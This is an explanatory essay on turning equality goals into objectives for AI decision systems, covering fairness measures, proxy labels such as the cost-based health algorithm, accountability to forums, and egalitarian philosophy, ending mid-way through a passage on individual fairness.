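# Giving equality goals to AI systems: specifying fairness, optimising a proxy, and keeping someone accountable

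## What it means to give an AI system an equality goal

An equality goal is an outcome a society wants, such as equal opportunity or equally shared burdens, before anyone has turned it into numbers. Governments and companies now use AI systems to pursue such goals in part, by choosing which benefit claims officials check, which applicants employers interview and which households receive aid. American states are spending millions of dollars on untested systems that scan food-aid applications for mistakes, according to Marketplace's *States are betting on AI to catch SNAP errors* (2026). IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* reports that Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) is trying out a model that picks claims for review under Universal Credit, the main benefit for people of working age. A computer can optimise only a quantity that somebody has stated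 or measured, and people who ask for equality rarely state one. Somebody else then has to choose the quantity, and it can be hard to find out later what they chose.

### From a council vote to a list of names

This example is invented, but Amsterdam has tried something similar. A city pays a housing benefit to 10,000 people, half of them under 45 and half older, and its investigators can make 2,000 checks a year. Each check involves letters, bank statements and sometimes an interview. The council votes to adopt the equality goal that checks should burden all groups equally.

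Officials now need a fairness measure, a number computed from the system's decisions that is meant to show how far the city has met the goal. They choose the gap between younger and older people in the share of correctly paid claimants whom the system flags, and they limit that gap to two percentage points. Engineers build the limit into an objective, the whole function that the system maximises or minimises. Here the objective is to catch as many overpayments as possible with 2,000 checks while staying within the limit. The model scores every claimant, the system flags those with high scores, and investigators send out letters.

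The council never mentioned age and could equally have meant nationality or disability. It also left open whether "burden" means a check or the distress that a check causes. An official decided both points, so the elected councillors made only the vaguest of the choices. *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas, 2019) describes this kind of discretion, drawing on six months of fieldwork with a corporate data science team. It concludes that the fairness of a project often depends as much on how people formulated the problem as on any property of the finished model.

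### Reading a table of right and wrong flags

Suppose an auditor later finds out the truth about all 10,000 claimants. The results are stacked here in two tables, one for each age group.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older, overpaid | 300 | 200 | 500 |
| Older, paid correctly | 450 | 4,050 | 4,500 |
| Younger, overpaid | 900 | 600 | 1,500 |
| Younger, paid correctly | 350 | 3,150 | 3,500 |

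The city overpaid 500 of the 5,000 older claimants, so their base rate, the share who actually have the property the model predicts, is 10%. The system flagged 300 of those 500 (true positives) and missed 200 (false negatives). It also flagged 450 people whose payments were correct (false positives) and left the other 4,050 alone (true negatives). The false positive rate is the share of correctly paid people whom the system flags, which is 450 out of 4,500, or 10%. For younger claimants it is 350 out of 3,500, also 10%, so the system is perfectly equal by the officials' measure.

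Other measures calculated from the same numbers give different results. The false positive share, the percentage of everyone in a group who is wrongly flagged, is 9% for older claimants and 7% for younger ones. If any check counts as a burden, the relevant measure is theVshare of each group that is checked, which is 15% for older claimants and 25% for younger ones. So an association of older claimants can complain that its members face more wrongful checks, younger claimants can complain that they are checked far more often, and officials can reply that a correctly paid person runs the same risk of being checked at any age. All three claims are arithmetically correct, so more counting can't settle their disagreement about which equality the council wanted.

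Outsiders usually see only the left-hand column. The Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group that IBTimes UK cites, found that only 21% of the DWP's reviews identify a payment error. Calculating a false positive rate also requires the number of correct claims that escaped review, and investigators seldom look at people who haven't been flagged. Unless the city also checks a random sample, it can only guess at the figures in the right-hand column of its table.

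### How a model comes to pursue an objective

The program that flags claimants is a classifier, which sorts cases into categories. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan describe the standard method in *Classification*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness and machine learning. Engineers collect past cases, each with the facts known at the time (earnings, household size, months on benefit) and a label for how the case turned out. They also give each of the four outcomes in the table a loss, a number for how bad that outcome is. A learning algorithm then searches for a rule with a low average loss over the examples. The rule usually combines a risk score, which estimates the probability *p* that a claimant with these facts is overpaid, with a threshold above which the system flags the claimant.

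The threshold depends on how bad each kind of error is. Suppose a missed overpayment counts as a loss of *m*, a wrongful check as a loss of *w*, and a correct decision as no loss. Flagging a claim then has the lower expected loss when *p* × *m* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *w*, or when *p* is greater than *w* / (*w* + *m*). If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is one half. If officials treat a missed overpayment as four times as bad as a wrongful check, it falls to one fifth, and the city will write to some people whose claims are almost four times as likely to be right as wrong. A fixed budget can also set the threshold, at the point where 2,000 scores lie above it. The council never voted on the four-to-one ratio, and nothing in the procedure concerns equality until an engineer adds it.

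The labels need as much scrutiny as the costs. The city wants to find people it overpays, but its files record only those whom an investigator examined and judged overpaid. The record is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what matters. If investigators used to check one neighbourhood more closely, that neighbourhood will have more recorded overpayments, and a model that predicts the records well will send investigators back there. In another chapter, *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan call such a proxy a "target of convenience" and give the example of police forces that use arrests in place of crimes because arrests are what they can count. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) list the difficulty of measuring what people care about as one of the recurring shortcomings of decisions based on prediction.

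More accurate prediction does not necessarily help the people the goal was meant to help. During the pandemic, Togo's government used satellite images and mobile-phone records to find poor people for emergency cash transfers. Devpolicy Blog's *Can better poverty prediction lead to better social protection?* (2026) reports that in the rural programme this method identified 47% of poor individuals, compared with 33% for targeting by area. But 15% of individuals lived in households without a phone, and they risked exclusion however good the model became.

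The fairness measure is itself a proxy for the equality goal. A false positive rate gives a polite letter the same weight as a three-month suspension of payments. The city could therefore stay within its limit even if older claimants got all the suspensions.

### A limit, a term or an instruction

The invented city gave its system the equality goal as a limit on a predictor. The system's job is still to find overpayments, and the fairness measure only rules out some solutions. Much technical work on fairness takes this approach. *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart's Law?* (Weerts, Royakkers and Pechenizkiy, 2022) describes it as a search for high predictive performance under a numerical constraint, such as a maximum difference in accuracy between groups. Engineers can impose the constraint by altering the training data, building it into the learning process, or adjusting the predictions afterwards.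 Weerts and colleagues doubt that a fairness measure remains a good measure once it has become a constraint. Even if it does, a limit of 2 points makes a gap of 1.9 as acceptable as no gap, while ruling out a gap of 2.1 regardless of what it would save.

A city can also make equality part of what the system maximises. This suits a system that allocates something, such as investigators' hours, home-care places or cash. The objective might be the money recovered minus €50,000 for every percentage point of difference between groups in the rate of wrongful checks. The system would then give up to €50,000 in recoveries to close the gap by a point, so anyone who reads the objective can see how much the city thinks equality is worth. The objective can also focus on the worst-off group. Gabriel (2022), in *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence*, draws on the political philosopher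 John Rawls to argue that AI systems in major institutions should make the worst-off as well off as they can, compared with other possible designs. An engineer who took that literally would maximise the position of the worst-off group and leave the gap between groups out of the objective.

The city could also state its goal in words. It could give a general-purpose language model the case files and tell it to choose 2,000 of them while burdening all groups equally. No official or engineer would have to pick a measure or write a formula. The resulting list would still fit one reading of "equally" better than another, but no person would have chosen that reading, and outsiders could discover it only by counting the decisions afterwards. The methods for doing so are limited. *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements* (2026) reviews the tests that developers use to rate AI agents, which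 are models that carry out tasks in several steps. It found no paper that met all of its criteria for public-sector use, and it describes fairness as much harder to define than cost.

One reason to prefer a formal objective, even though it is crude, is that people have to agree on it first. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan discuss research by Rebecca Johnson and Simone Zhang on rules for allocating housing assistance. Housing authorities ranked veterans above households with especially heavy rent burdens, but rarely made the reasons explicit in their deliberations. If they had been choosing a target for a model to predict, they would have had to agree on one. Giving an AI system an instruction in words would let them avoid that discussion again.

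### Accountability as a relation

A body that delegates a goal may still have to answer for it. Most research on algorithmic accountability borrows its definition from Mark Bovens, a scholar of public administration who was writing about the European Union. His *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Parliaments, courts, audit offices and professional tribunals are all forums. Bovens is less sure about interest groups and public panels, which often cannot pass judgement or impose a sanction.

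Scholars have disagreed about whether consequences belong in the definition of accountability. Bovens includes them because the possibility of a sanction, even if nobody ever imposes one, distinguishes being held to account from merely providing information. For him, consequences include a fine, a resignation, ruinous publicity, and a forum's power to block or amend the actor's decision.

On this definition, a city that publishes its model's code is transparent but not yet accountable, because no particular body has to examine the code or can demand an answer about it. Cooper and colleagues (2022), in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, report that those who apply Bovens to algorithms also consider transparency necessary but insufficient. Consulting residents before the launch is participation rather than accountability, because actors give account after the fact. Responsibility,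 in the sense of a conscientious wish to act fairly, is a virtue an official can have without answering to anyone. Legal liability is one consequence that one kind of forum, a court, can impose. A minister may have to resign over a system that broke no law, and Bovens noted that most European countries shield public bodies from criminal prosecution altogether.

Bovens's actor is a person or an organisation. A language model can produce text that reads like a justification, but it holds no office and has no budget to lose, so "the algorithm decided" doesn't identify an actor. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* warns that software tends to disperse accountability because nobody seems to have made the decision. The opposite problem is having too many possible actors, which Bovens calls the problem of many hands. A forum can hold the organisation liable as a whole, hold its head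 responsible, blame any member for everything, or judge each person on their own contribution. *Computer Says No* (2021) follows the researcher Wieringa in expecting several actors to owe explanations at different stages of an algorithmic system's life. *A relationship and not a thing* (2022) adds the public as a third party alongside developers and regulators, and examines the obstacles people face when they demand changes to a harmful system.

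Another DWP model, which scores requests for advance payments of Universal Credit for fraud risk, has had much of this scrutiny. Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee* reports that Parliament's Public Accounts Committee found the department had not done enough to understand the impact of machine learning, and that the department committed to publishing an analysis of bias. In July 2025 the department published a fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, in which officials considered the measured disparities alongside the scale of the fraud, the safeguards and the timeliness of payments. IMA (2026), a watchdog for the rights of EU citizens in Britain, went through that assessment with the department. The department has therefore been questioned and has explained itself publicly, but it is less clear whether any of these bodies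 could have made it withdraw the model.

### Four conditions

Applied to a delegated equality goal, Bovens's definition yields four conditions. Accountability fails if any one of them does.

1. Someone identifiable chose the goal. In the invented city the council chose the sentence and an official chose the two-point limit, and both names should be on file. The DWP's public record for its advances model, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, has a field for a senior responsible owner, which helps, although the owner of a system may not be the person who picked the measure. Nor does a name establish a right to decide. Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, complain that researchers have studied at length what makes automated decisions fair and have paid little attention to why those in control are entitled to make them.

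2. The choice can be stated and justified. Gabriel argues that purely private aims cannot justify AI in certain public roles, and that developers and deployers have a duty to test their systems beforehand and explain the performance in nontechnical language. Without a stated goal, critics cannot tell a mistake from an intention. One American health-care algorithm predicted patients' costs as a proxy for their needs, and so understated the needs of Black patients. People usually retell this as an error, but Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan point out that the health system may have wanted to cut costs all along, in which case the proxy was sound and the goal was the problem.

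3. Departures from the goal can be detected. Someone outside the system's builders needs records of its decisions, some knowledge of the people it did not flag, and access for long enough to notice drift, a change over time in how the decisions relate to the goal. Such scrutiny is uncommon. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an independent audit of a public employment agency using five years of real decisions, found comparatively few evaluations of public systems in actual use.

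4. A forum can impose consequences and reverse the choice. This is stricter than Bovens, for whom a consequence of some kind is enough. The reason is practical: a fine leaves the model running, and the same people get the same letters next month. If a court ruled that the invented city had picked the wrong measure, the city would have to retrain the model, or go back to choosing cases by hand or by lot. If it has meanwhile let go the staff who knew how to select cases, it may win time to comply and still be unable to.

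## Deciding which kind of equality is wanted

A council that votes for equality still has to decide what it wants to make equal. Philosophers have debated this for decades, and the council would give the same public money to different people depending on which answer it followed. An official who picks a fairness measure takes a side in this debate, often without knowing the debate exists.

Suppose the invented city offers 100 free places on a year-long course for electricians. Two hundred people apply from the north side, which had good schools, and 200 from the south side, where the schools lacked maths teachers for years. On the entry test, 80 northerners and 20 southerners score high, and the other 300 applicants score low. Officials rate everyone's prospects in points, and a point is an equally large benefit whoever gets it. No real city could measure prospects this precisely. The high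 scorers have 20 points each, and the course would raise them to 26. The low scorers have 12 each, and the course would raise them to 16.

Ranking people by test score gives the north 80 places and the south 20, and produces the largest total gain, 600 points.

### Equality of what?

A utilitarian would defend that list as a form of equal treatment, because a point counts the same no matter who receives it. Sen (1979), in *Equality of What?*, agreed that this is a kind of equality but argued that it is far too narrow. He imagined a disabled person who gets half as much satisfaction from any income as someone who is very easily pleased. Maximising total satisfaction would mean giving the disabled person less money, when he already gets less satisfaction from it. Similarly, the low scorers start lower and get no places because they gain less from the course.

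In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls allowed social and economic inequalities on two conditions. They must attach to positions open to everyone under fair equality of opportunity, and they must be to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged. Fair opportunity requires more than an unbiased test. On Gabriel's reading, people of similar ability should have roughly equal prospects whatever their race, sex or class. If talent is spread evenly across the city, that suggests admitting the best 50 applicants from each side. Thirty southerners who did badly on the test would then get in ahead of 30 northerners who did well, and the total gain would fall to 540 points. Nobody can observe the talent that a bad school failed to develop, so the case for an even split depends on assuming that talent is evenly spread.

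Rawls's other condition, the difference principle, favours the 300 people at 12 points. But he wrote both conditions for a society's main institutions taken together, so a follower of his might let one course go to the best prepared if taxes and schools made up for it.

Rawls measured advantage by primary goods, such as rights, opportunities and income. Sen objected that this ignores what the goods do for people. A wheelchair user with an average income can have an average share of primary goods and still be unable to get around. Satisfaction is no better a measure, because the same person may be cheerful by temperament or have learned to expect little. Sen proposed looking at basic capabilities instead, meaning whether a person can move about, eat properly, find shelter and take part in community life.

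A place on a course is a good in this sense, and giving each side 50 places may not produce 50 electricians from each. Someone who follows Sen would ask how many southerners could wire a house at the end of the year, and might give up ten places to pay for a term of maths before the course. Sen offered no formula for weighing one capability against another. He thought the weights would depend on the society.

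### Luck, choice and standing as an equal

Luck egalitarians care a great deal about why the low scorers scored low. Arneson (1999), who defends a version of the view, describes its aim as removing, as far as possible, the effects of bad luck that people suffer through no fault or choice of their own. Inequalities that come from voluntary choices are acceptable on this view. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin called unchosen luck "brute luck" and the results of deliberate gambles "option luck".

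Suppose 20 of the 120 low-scoring northerners missed school through illness. The other 100 went to good schools and, as adults, ignored free evening classes that would have brought them up to standard. The south side had no such classes, so all 180 of its low scorers were unlucky. A luck egalitarian would draw lots among the 200 unlucky people, and on average 90 places would go to southerners and 10 to northerners.

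Anderson (1999), in *What Is the Point of Equality?*, considers this approach insulting. Officials would have to investigate each applicant's past to judge how responsibly they had behaved. Applicants would claim help on the grounds that they were inferior to other people, and anyone who had once chosen badly could lose all help. She argues that egalitarian movements were fighting oppression rather than bad luck, and that they wanted a community whose members deal with each other as equals. Goods matter to her mainly because of how they affect those relationships.

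Her view, which she calls democratic equality, affects who gets what. Every law-abiding citizen should have access, throughout life, to the capabilities needed to stand as an equal in society, including the education needed to develop their talents. This requires that everyone have the same number of votes, but for most other things it requires only that people have enough. An American needs to be able to read English, for example, but has no claim to doctoral training in literature.

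If the low scorers lack the schooling to earn a decent living, Anderson's argument gives all 300 of them a claim to a place, including those who skipped the evening classes. A lottery among them would give the south 60 places on average and the north 40. But it would leave 200 people without what the city owes them, so she would have to object to offering only 100 places. If all 400 applicants already had enough schooling to earn a decent living, she would have much less reason to object to ranking by score, provided the test didn't exclude people for being southerners.

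### Equality or priority

A lottery among the low scorers also appeals to people who have no interest in equality as such. In *Equality or Priority?*, Parfit (1995) separated two views that often go together. Telic egalitarians believe it is bad in itself if some people are worse off than others. Prioritarians believe that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, regardless of how well off others are. In Parfit's analogy, people high on a mountain find it hard to breathe, and would find it just as hard if nobody were lower down.

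For a prioritarian, the city is choosing between 6 points for someone at 20 and 4 points for someone at 12. The low scorers should get the places if a point for someone at 12 matters more than one and a half times as much as a point for someone at 20. Parfit admitted that the view doesn't determine how much more it matters, so somebody has to use judgement.

Telic egalitarians would choose the same people here as prioritarians, but the two would disagree if the course turned out to be useless to anyone without school maths. Running it would then raise 100 people from 20 points to 26 and leave 300 at 12, widening the gap from 8 points to 14. A telic egalitarian has to say that cancelling the course would be better in one way, although it would help nobody. This is levelling down, and Parfit's Levelling Down Objection is that nothing about it is good. His harsher example is blinding the sighted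 so that they are no better off than the blind.

Most egalitarians also want people to be well off, so they would run the course. But the objection is that the smaller gap is no reason at all to cancel it, and their willingness to run it does not answer that. Parfit (2012) returned to this point and insisted that we should reject a moral theory that makes implausible claims about which facts can make an outcome better, even if its overall verdicts are sensible.

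Parfit described one way to avoid this problem. Deontic egalitarians object to inequality only when it is unjust, and injustice requires somebody to have done wrong. If the city underfunded the southern schools, it owes the southerners redress, which it can provide only by making them better off. But deontic egalitarians have no objection to inequalities that nobody caused.

Temkin, in *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, defends the telic view. He traces the objection's appeal to an assumption he calls the Slogan, that one situation cannot be worse than another if it is worse for no one, and he thinks this assumption is false. If sinners came to live better lives than saints, while the saints lived exactly as before, nobody would be worse off, yet many people would see something wrong with the result. The thinking behind the Slogan also conflicts with prioritarianism,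 which holds that a 4-point gain for a poor person makes a better outcome than a 4-point gain for a rich one, although both people benefit equally. Temkin accepts that a world where everyone is blind is better in one respect than a world where only some are, but he holds that it would still be wrong to blind anyone, because equality is one value among several.

Temkin shows that the objection needs more support than it usually gets, but he doesn't show that levelling down is good in any way. A reader who rejects the Slogan can still find his verdict on the blind unbelievable. More importantly for the city, neither philosopher thinks anyone should care about equality alone. A fairness measure defined as a gap between groups measures only equality, so it would count cancelling the course as an improvement.

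### What a fairness measure leaves out

Before the course, northerners average 15.2 points and southerners 12.8, a gap of 2.4. Each way of choosing would change the gap as follows. Figures for the lotteries are averages.

| How the city chooses | South | North | Total gain | Gap afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest test scores | 20 | 80 | 600 | 4.2 |
| Best 50 from each side (fair opportunity) | 50 | 50 | 540 | 2.7 |
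| Lottery among all 400 | 50 | 50 | 450 | 2.6 |
| Lottery among low scorers (priority, democratic equality) | 60 | 40 | 400 | 2.0 |
| Lottery among the unlucky (luck egalitarianism) | 90 | 10 | 400 | 0.8 |

Ranking by score nearly doubles the gap, yet it would pass many fairness tests. Kasy and Abebe (2020) explain in *Fairness, Equality, and Power in Algorithmic Decision-Making* that the leading definitions of fairness require an algorithm to treat people of equal "merit" equally. A northerner and a southerner with the same test score do get the same decision, so any inequality that follows from the scores looks legitimate. But *Fairness and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that where people grow up affects which talents they get to develop. Better prediction doesn't help, because a procedure that accurately tracks unevenly distributed merit will reproduce the existing pattern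 in ways that a more random one would not, as Eidelson (2021) observes in *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction*. In the table, ranking leaves a gap of 4.2 points and a lottery among everyone leaves 2.6.

Kasy and Abebe also object that fairness measures cover only how the algorithm treats people, and not its effect on inequality outside. They would have the city estimate that causal effect, which is shown in the last column. Choosing the best 50 from each side slightly widens the gap, even though both sides get the same number of places, because the northerners selected are all high scorers and gain more from their places.

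That same list gives no places to the 120 low scorers on the north side. Comparing the two sides would not reveal this, because most fairness measures compare groups and ignore differences within them. Changing the objective does not automatically solve the problem. *Disaggregated Interventions to Reduce Inequality* (2021) considers the case where the decision-maker's objective is the same as the measure of inequality. If the city minimised the gap between the two averages, it would send all 100 places south. The gap would fall to 0.2, but the 120 northerners at 12 points would still get no places.

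The table doesn't show who decided that the city needed electricians, or that a maths test should select them. In their slides on *Fairness, equality, and power in algorithmic decision making*, Abebe and Kasy (2021) ask who has the power to pick an algorithm's objective function. Officials could produce a perfectly equal list even if neither side of the city could question them.

Arvind Narayanan, who co-wrote the textbook on fairness and machine learning, now doubts the whole approach. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, argues that people now use fairness as a proxy for justice, which keeps them from asking whether anyone should be making the decision at all. His main example is COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica found that its false positive rate was nearly twice as high for Black defendants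 as for white ones, and a large research literature followed. Narayanan argues that even if they had found no disparity, courts would still be jailing people for crimes they might commit, and that comparing racial groups cannot show whether this is just. He cites a survey by Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson that asked people to choose between being the victim of a crime and spending time in jail. Stevenson and Mayson concluded that only an extremely high risk of serious crime could justify detention, and that no existing tool can identify people who pose such a risk.

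Narayanan uses hiring software as an example of a tool that may not work at all. Vendors advertise that their products have passed bias audits, but he knows of none that has let outsiders check whether its product predicts job performance. One tool gave the same candidate a much higher score when journalists digitally added a bookshelf to the background of a video interview. A tool that scored applicants at random would treat all groups alike, but applicants for low-paid jobs would still have to perform in its interviews.

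He would probably also question the limit of 100 places. The money spent on a model for selecting applicants could pay for more places, and he cites work by Juan Carlos Perdomo showing that, under certain conditions, widening access does more good than improving targeting.

### The case for narrow measures

All this is a strong reason not to treat a passed fairness test as permission to go ahead, but a weaker reason not to run the test. Somebody had to count places by side of the city before anyone could object to 80 and 20. Narayanan himself grants that bias is easier to measure in one central system than across hundreds of separate human decisions, and that the numbers have drawn attention to old injustices. He also lists some repairs: Amazon scrapped a CV-screening program that was biased by gender, Facebook changed how it delivers adverts, and a British police force altered a risk tool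 that flagged too many people from poor neighbourhoods. Public scrutiny, sometimes backed by legal action, brought about these changes without anyone having to settle a theory of justice first. Critics often say that small repairs delay larger reforms, a claim Narayanan thinks is hard to test.

The other reason to keep narrow measures is legal. A court cannot easily rule on whether a city's schools and job market are just, but it can compare two rejection rates and ask an employer to explain the difference. How far courts can go in doing this depends on the country. *A More Equal Future?* (Simons and Frankel, 2022) distinguishes two principles behind American discrimination law. Anti-classification forbids decision-makers from using traits such as race or sex. Anti-subordination is meant to stop decisions from keeping some groups under the power of others.

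The two principles can require opposite things. Simons and Frankel imagine a social network whose software shows women adverts for worse-paid jobs because women have clicked on such adverts before. The engineers find that the best way to narrow the difference is to let the model take gender into account, but the company's lawyers tell them that American law forbids it. Simons and Frankel think anti-classification has been winning in American courts for half a century, and less so in Britain. A measured disparity can therefore give a court grounds to act even when the law forbids the most effective remedy.

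It seems sensible, then, to use narrow measures to find problems and to define the goal some other way. Narayanan reports that he and his co-authors came to much the same view, that fairness measures are at best diagnostics and nobody should treat them as constraints to satisfy. *Relative notions of fairness*, a chapter of their textbook, describes statistical criteria as helping to highlight differences between groups, and separately discusses why anyone should object to those differences.

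### Agreeing without a shared theory

The council will never agree on a philosophy, but it may still agree on a policy. In the 1990s the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein described "incompletely theorised agreements", in which people agree on a result but not on the deeper reasons for it, as judges routinely do. Suppose a councillor proposes reserving at least 50 places for southerners. A Rawlsian can vote for that because talent is evenly spread, a luck egalitarian because southerners had no say in their schooling, a prioritarian because most of the worst-off applicants live in the south, and a follower of Anderson because the city has treated the south as second class. Each might prefer another list, but all prefer this one to ranking by score. If their views do not overlap in this way, the city needs a procedure for deciding between them.

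Sunstein also noticed the opposite kind of agreement, in which people accept an abstract principle but disagree about what it means in practice. The council's vote that checks should "burden all groups equally" was one example. Constitutions contain many such agreements, and courts can work out the details over many years, but an engineer needs them before the system runs.

Narayanan finds a precedent for agreeing on particulars in a 1959 essay by the political scientist Charles Lindblom. Lindblom argued that officials usually compare actual policies, and count one as good if they can agree on it, rather than settling their values first and then looking for a policy to match. People find out how much they value speed against accuracy, for example, by choosing between options that offer different amounts of each. Narayanan suggests that with automated systems, too, people may have to deliberate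 about values while they build and test models. The council might make more progress by voting on the rows of a table like the one above than by debating the meaning of equality.

An agreement of this kind covers only the circumstances its makers had in mind. Suppose the southern schools get their maths teachers and the city opens evening classes there. In a few years the luck egalitarian may have no reason left to support the 50 places, and the prioritarian will want to help poor applicants wherever they live, but the number will still be in the code. A northerner who scored well and was turned away can also fairly ask why, and the city will have four inconsistent answers. The city should record all four with the number, because otherwise nobody can tell when the agreement no longer applies.

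## Choosing what to predict and which disparity to measure

The example of the electricians' course assumed that officials could see everyone's prospects, but real officials have only records to go on. After a council has agreed on the kind of equality it wants, somebody still has to choose what the model predicts and which gap between groups the city will measure. The choice of prediction comes first, because a system can look fair by every measure if all the measures use the wrong quantity.

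### A health algorithm that predicted spending

American hospitals run care management programmes that give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals use commercial software to find the patients who would benefit most. By industry estimates, such software scores about 200 million people a year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, examined one widely used product. They had access to its inputs, its scores, the quantity it predicted and the patients' medical records, which outside researchers rarely get. Their sample was 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically put patients who scored above the 97th percentile forward for its programme, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

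At the 97th percentile of the software's risk scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. The software did not use race. Its developer had trained it to predict each patient's medical costs, assuming that the people who need the most care cost the most. But among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients' care cost $1,801 a year less than white patients', so an accurate forecast of spending understated how ill Black patients were. Everyone in the sample had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues suggest other causes for the gap in spending, such as trouble getting to a clinic or away from work, distrust of the health system, and the way doctors perceive Black patients.

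An auditor who compared the forecasts with actual spending would have found little wrong. At the median score, care went on to cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients.

To estimate the damage, the researchers simulated a different list by repeatedly swapping a white patient above the cut-off with a sicker Black patient below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. Black patients' share of the people above the 97th percentile rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. No real algorithm could be expected to match that, because the simulation used illnesses that doctors recorded after the software had made its forecast. The researchers also trained new models on the hospital's own data, changing only the quantity predicted. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total costs, 21.0% when it predicted avoidable costs such as emergency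 visits, and 26.7% when it predicted active chronic conditions. The rise from 14.1% to 26.7% is a better guide than the simulation to what a developer could achieve by changing the label alone.

Doctors made the final enrolment decisions but corrected little of this bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% if the hospital had chosen patients at random within each band of scores. The manufacturer then repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. It worked with the researchers on an index combining predicted health with predicted cost, which reduced the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84%.

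### Testing whether a number stands for the right thing

Social scientists have long had to measure constructs, which are things nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence or social class. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) applies social scientists' methods to algorithms. Health need is a construct, and healthcare costs are one way to measure it. Every such measure depends on testable assumptions.

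Some tests check reliability, meaning whether the same situation produces the same number each time. Universal Credit's income calculation was unreliable. According to Human Rights Watch, the system totalled a claimant's wages over a month that began when they applied. Someone paid on 30 March and again on 29 April could appear to have earned twice their monthly salary and lose benefit as a result. Developers could have caught this by moving the start date and checking whether the income figure changed.

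Construct validity, which is harder to establish, is whether the number captures the construct at all. Jacobs and Wallach divide it into seven aspects. Costs would have passed the easiest, face validity, because very sick people do run up large bills, so the results look plausible. But costs lack content validity, which requires a measure to cover everything that belongs to the construct and nothing else. A patient's bills depend on access to care as well as on health, and anyone who knows how hospitals charge could have pointed that out before seeing any data.

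Other tests need data. For discriminant validity, an analyst checks whether the number correlates with something it shouldn't. Only 18% of the patients the software selected were Black, although Black Americans have worse health on average, so a measure of need should have selected more Black patients. For predictive validity, the analyst checks the number against related facts that the model left out. Obermeyer and colleagues used blood tests and blood pressure readings, and found that Black and white patients with the same score were not equally healthy. For hypothesis validity, the analyst similarly checks whether the numbers support what researchers already believe about the construct.

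Convergent validity, or agreement with established measures of the same thing, can mislead. Jacobs and Wallach warn that crime-prediction tools will agree with one another if they all rely on arrests. Health software has the same problem, because most of the industry predicts costs. The last aspect, consequential validity, covers what happens once people act on the numbers. American school districts encouraged teachers to teach to the test by scoring them on their pupils' test results.

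None of these tests has a pass mark, and each result has to be compared with something. Even the count of chronic conditions is a proxy for health. An illness enters the records only after a doctor diagnoses it, so patients who rarely see a doctor may look healthier than they are, and the true gap could be wider than the recorded 4.8 conditions against 3.8.

Jacobs and Wallach treat fairness as a construct too, and a contested one. When two fairness measures disagree, each may accurately measure a different idea of fairness. People then have to argue about values, and most of the people the system affects can't take part if the argument is conducted in formulas.

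### What each measure counts

The earlier housing-benefit example shows how much the common measures can differ. In that invented city, officials had overpaid 10% of older claimants and 30% of younger ones, and the system flagged some claimants in each group for a check. In the table, P(*A* given *B*) means the probability of *A* among people for whom *B* is true. A measure is perfectly equal when both groups have the same figure.

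| Measure | Formula for each group | Older | Younger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | P(flagged given group) | 15% | 25% |
| Equal false positive rates | P(flagged given group and paid correctly) | 10% | 10% |
| Equal miss rates | P(not flagged given group and overpaid) | 40% | 40% |
| Equal precision | P(overpaid given group and flagged) | 40% | 72% |
| Equal false positive share | P(flagged and paid correctly given group) | 9% | 7% |

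Statistical parity means that groups should receive equal portions of a benefit or burden, whatever the differences between them. Officials can calculate it without knowing which claims were wrong, and *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) gives this as a reason many legal and professional frameworks have adopted it. American employment regulators use a looser version, the four-fifths rule. In an article reprinted in Stoyanovich and Wood's *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, Matt Kusner and Joshua Loftus explain that if 25% of women receive job offers and no group does better, at least 20% of men should receive them. They add that parity makes little sense for arrests over violent crime, because men commit much more of it.

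People who have done nothing wrong should face the same risk of a check whatever their group, and equal false positive rates ensure this. Equal miss rates give people who do have the predicted property the same chance of being flagged in every group, which matters most when a flag brings help.

Equal precision means that a flag is equally strong evidence against anyone. It fails in this city, where 60% of flagged older claimants were paid correctly, compared with 28% of flagged younger ones. An investigator who knew this would have good reason to take a flag on an older claimant less seriously.

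The false positive share measures how much wrongful suspicion falls on a group as a community, per head. It equals the false positive rate multiplied by the share of the group who were paid correctly, so it can be oddly low for groups with high base rates. If the city had overpaid 90% of a group and flagged everyone else in it, the false positive share would be only 10%, even though the false positive rate would be 100%.

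An auditor can calculate statistical parity, precision and the false positive share by following up the flagged cases and counting the members of each group. False positive rates and miss rates are harder to calculate because they also require a random sample of the claims that the system did not flag.

Bian and You (2025) collect formulas for these and many other measures in *Fairness Research For Machine Learning Should Integrate Societal Considerations*, and criticise most of them for handling only one trait with two values. For instance, comparing older and younger claimants could hide a problem that affects only older women.

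### Comparing individuals instead of groups

Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed individual fairness in 2012. The idea is that similar people should get similar decisions, and the formula is

*D*(*h*(*x*), *h*(*x′*)) ≤ *λ* × *d*(*x*, *x′*)

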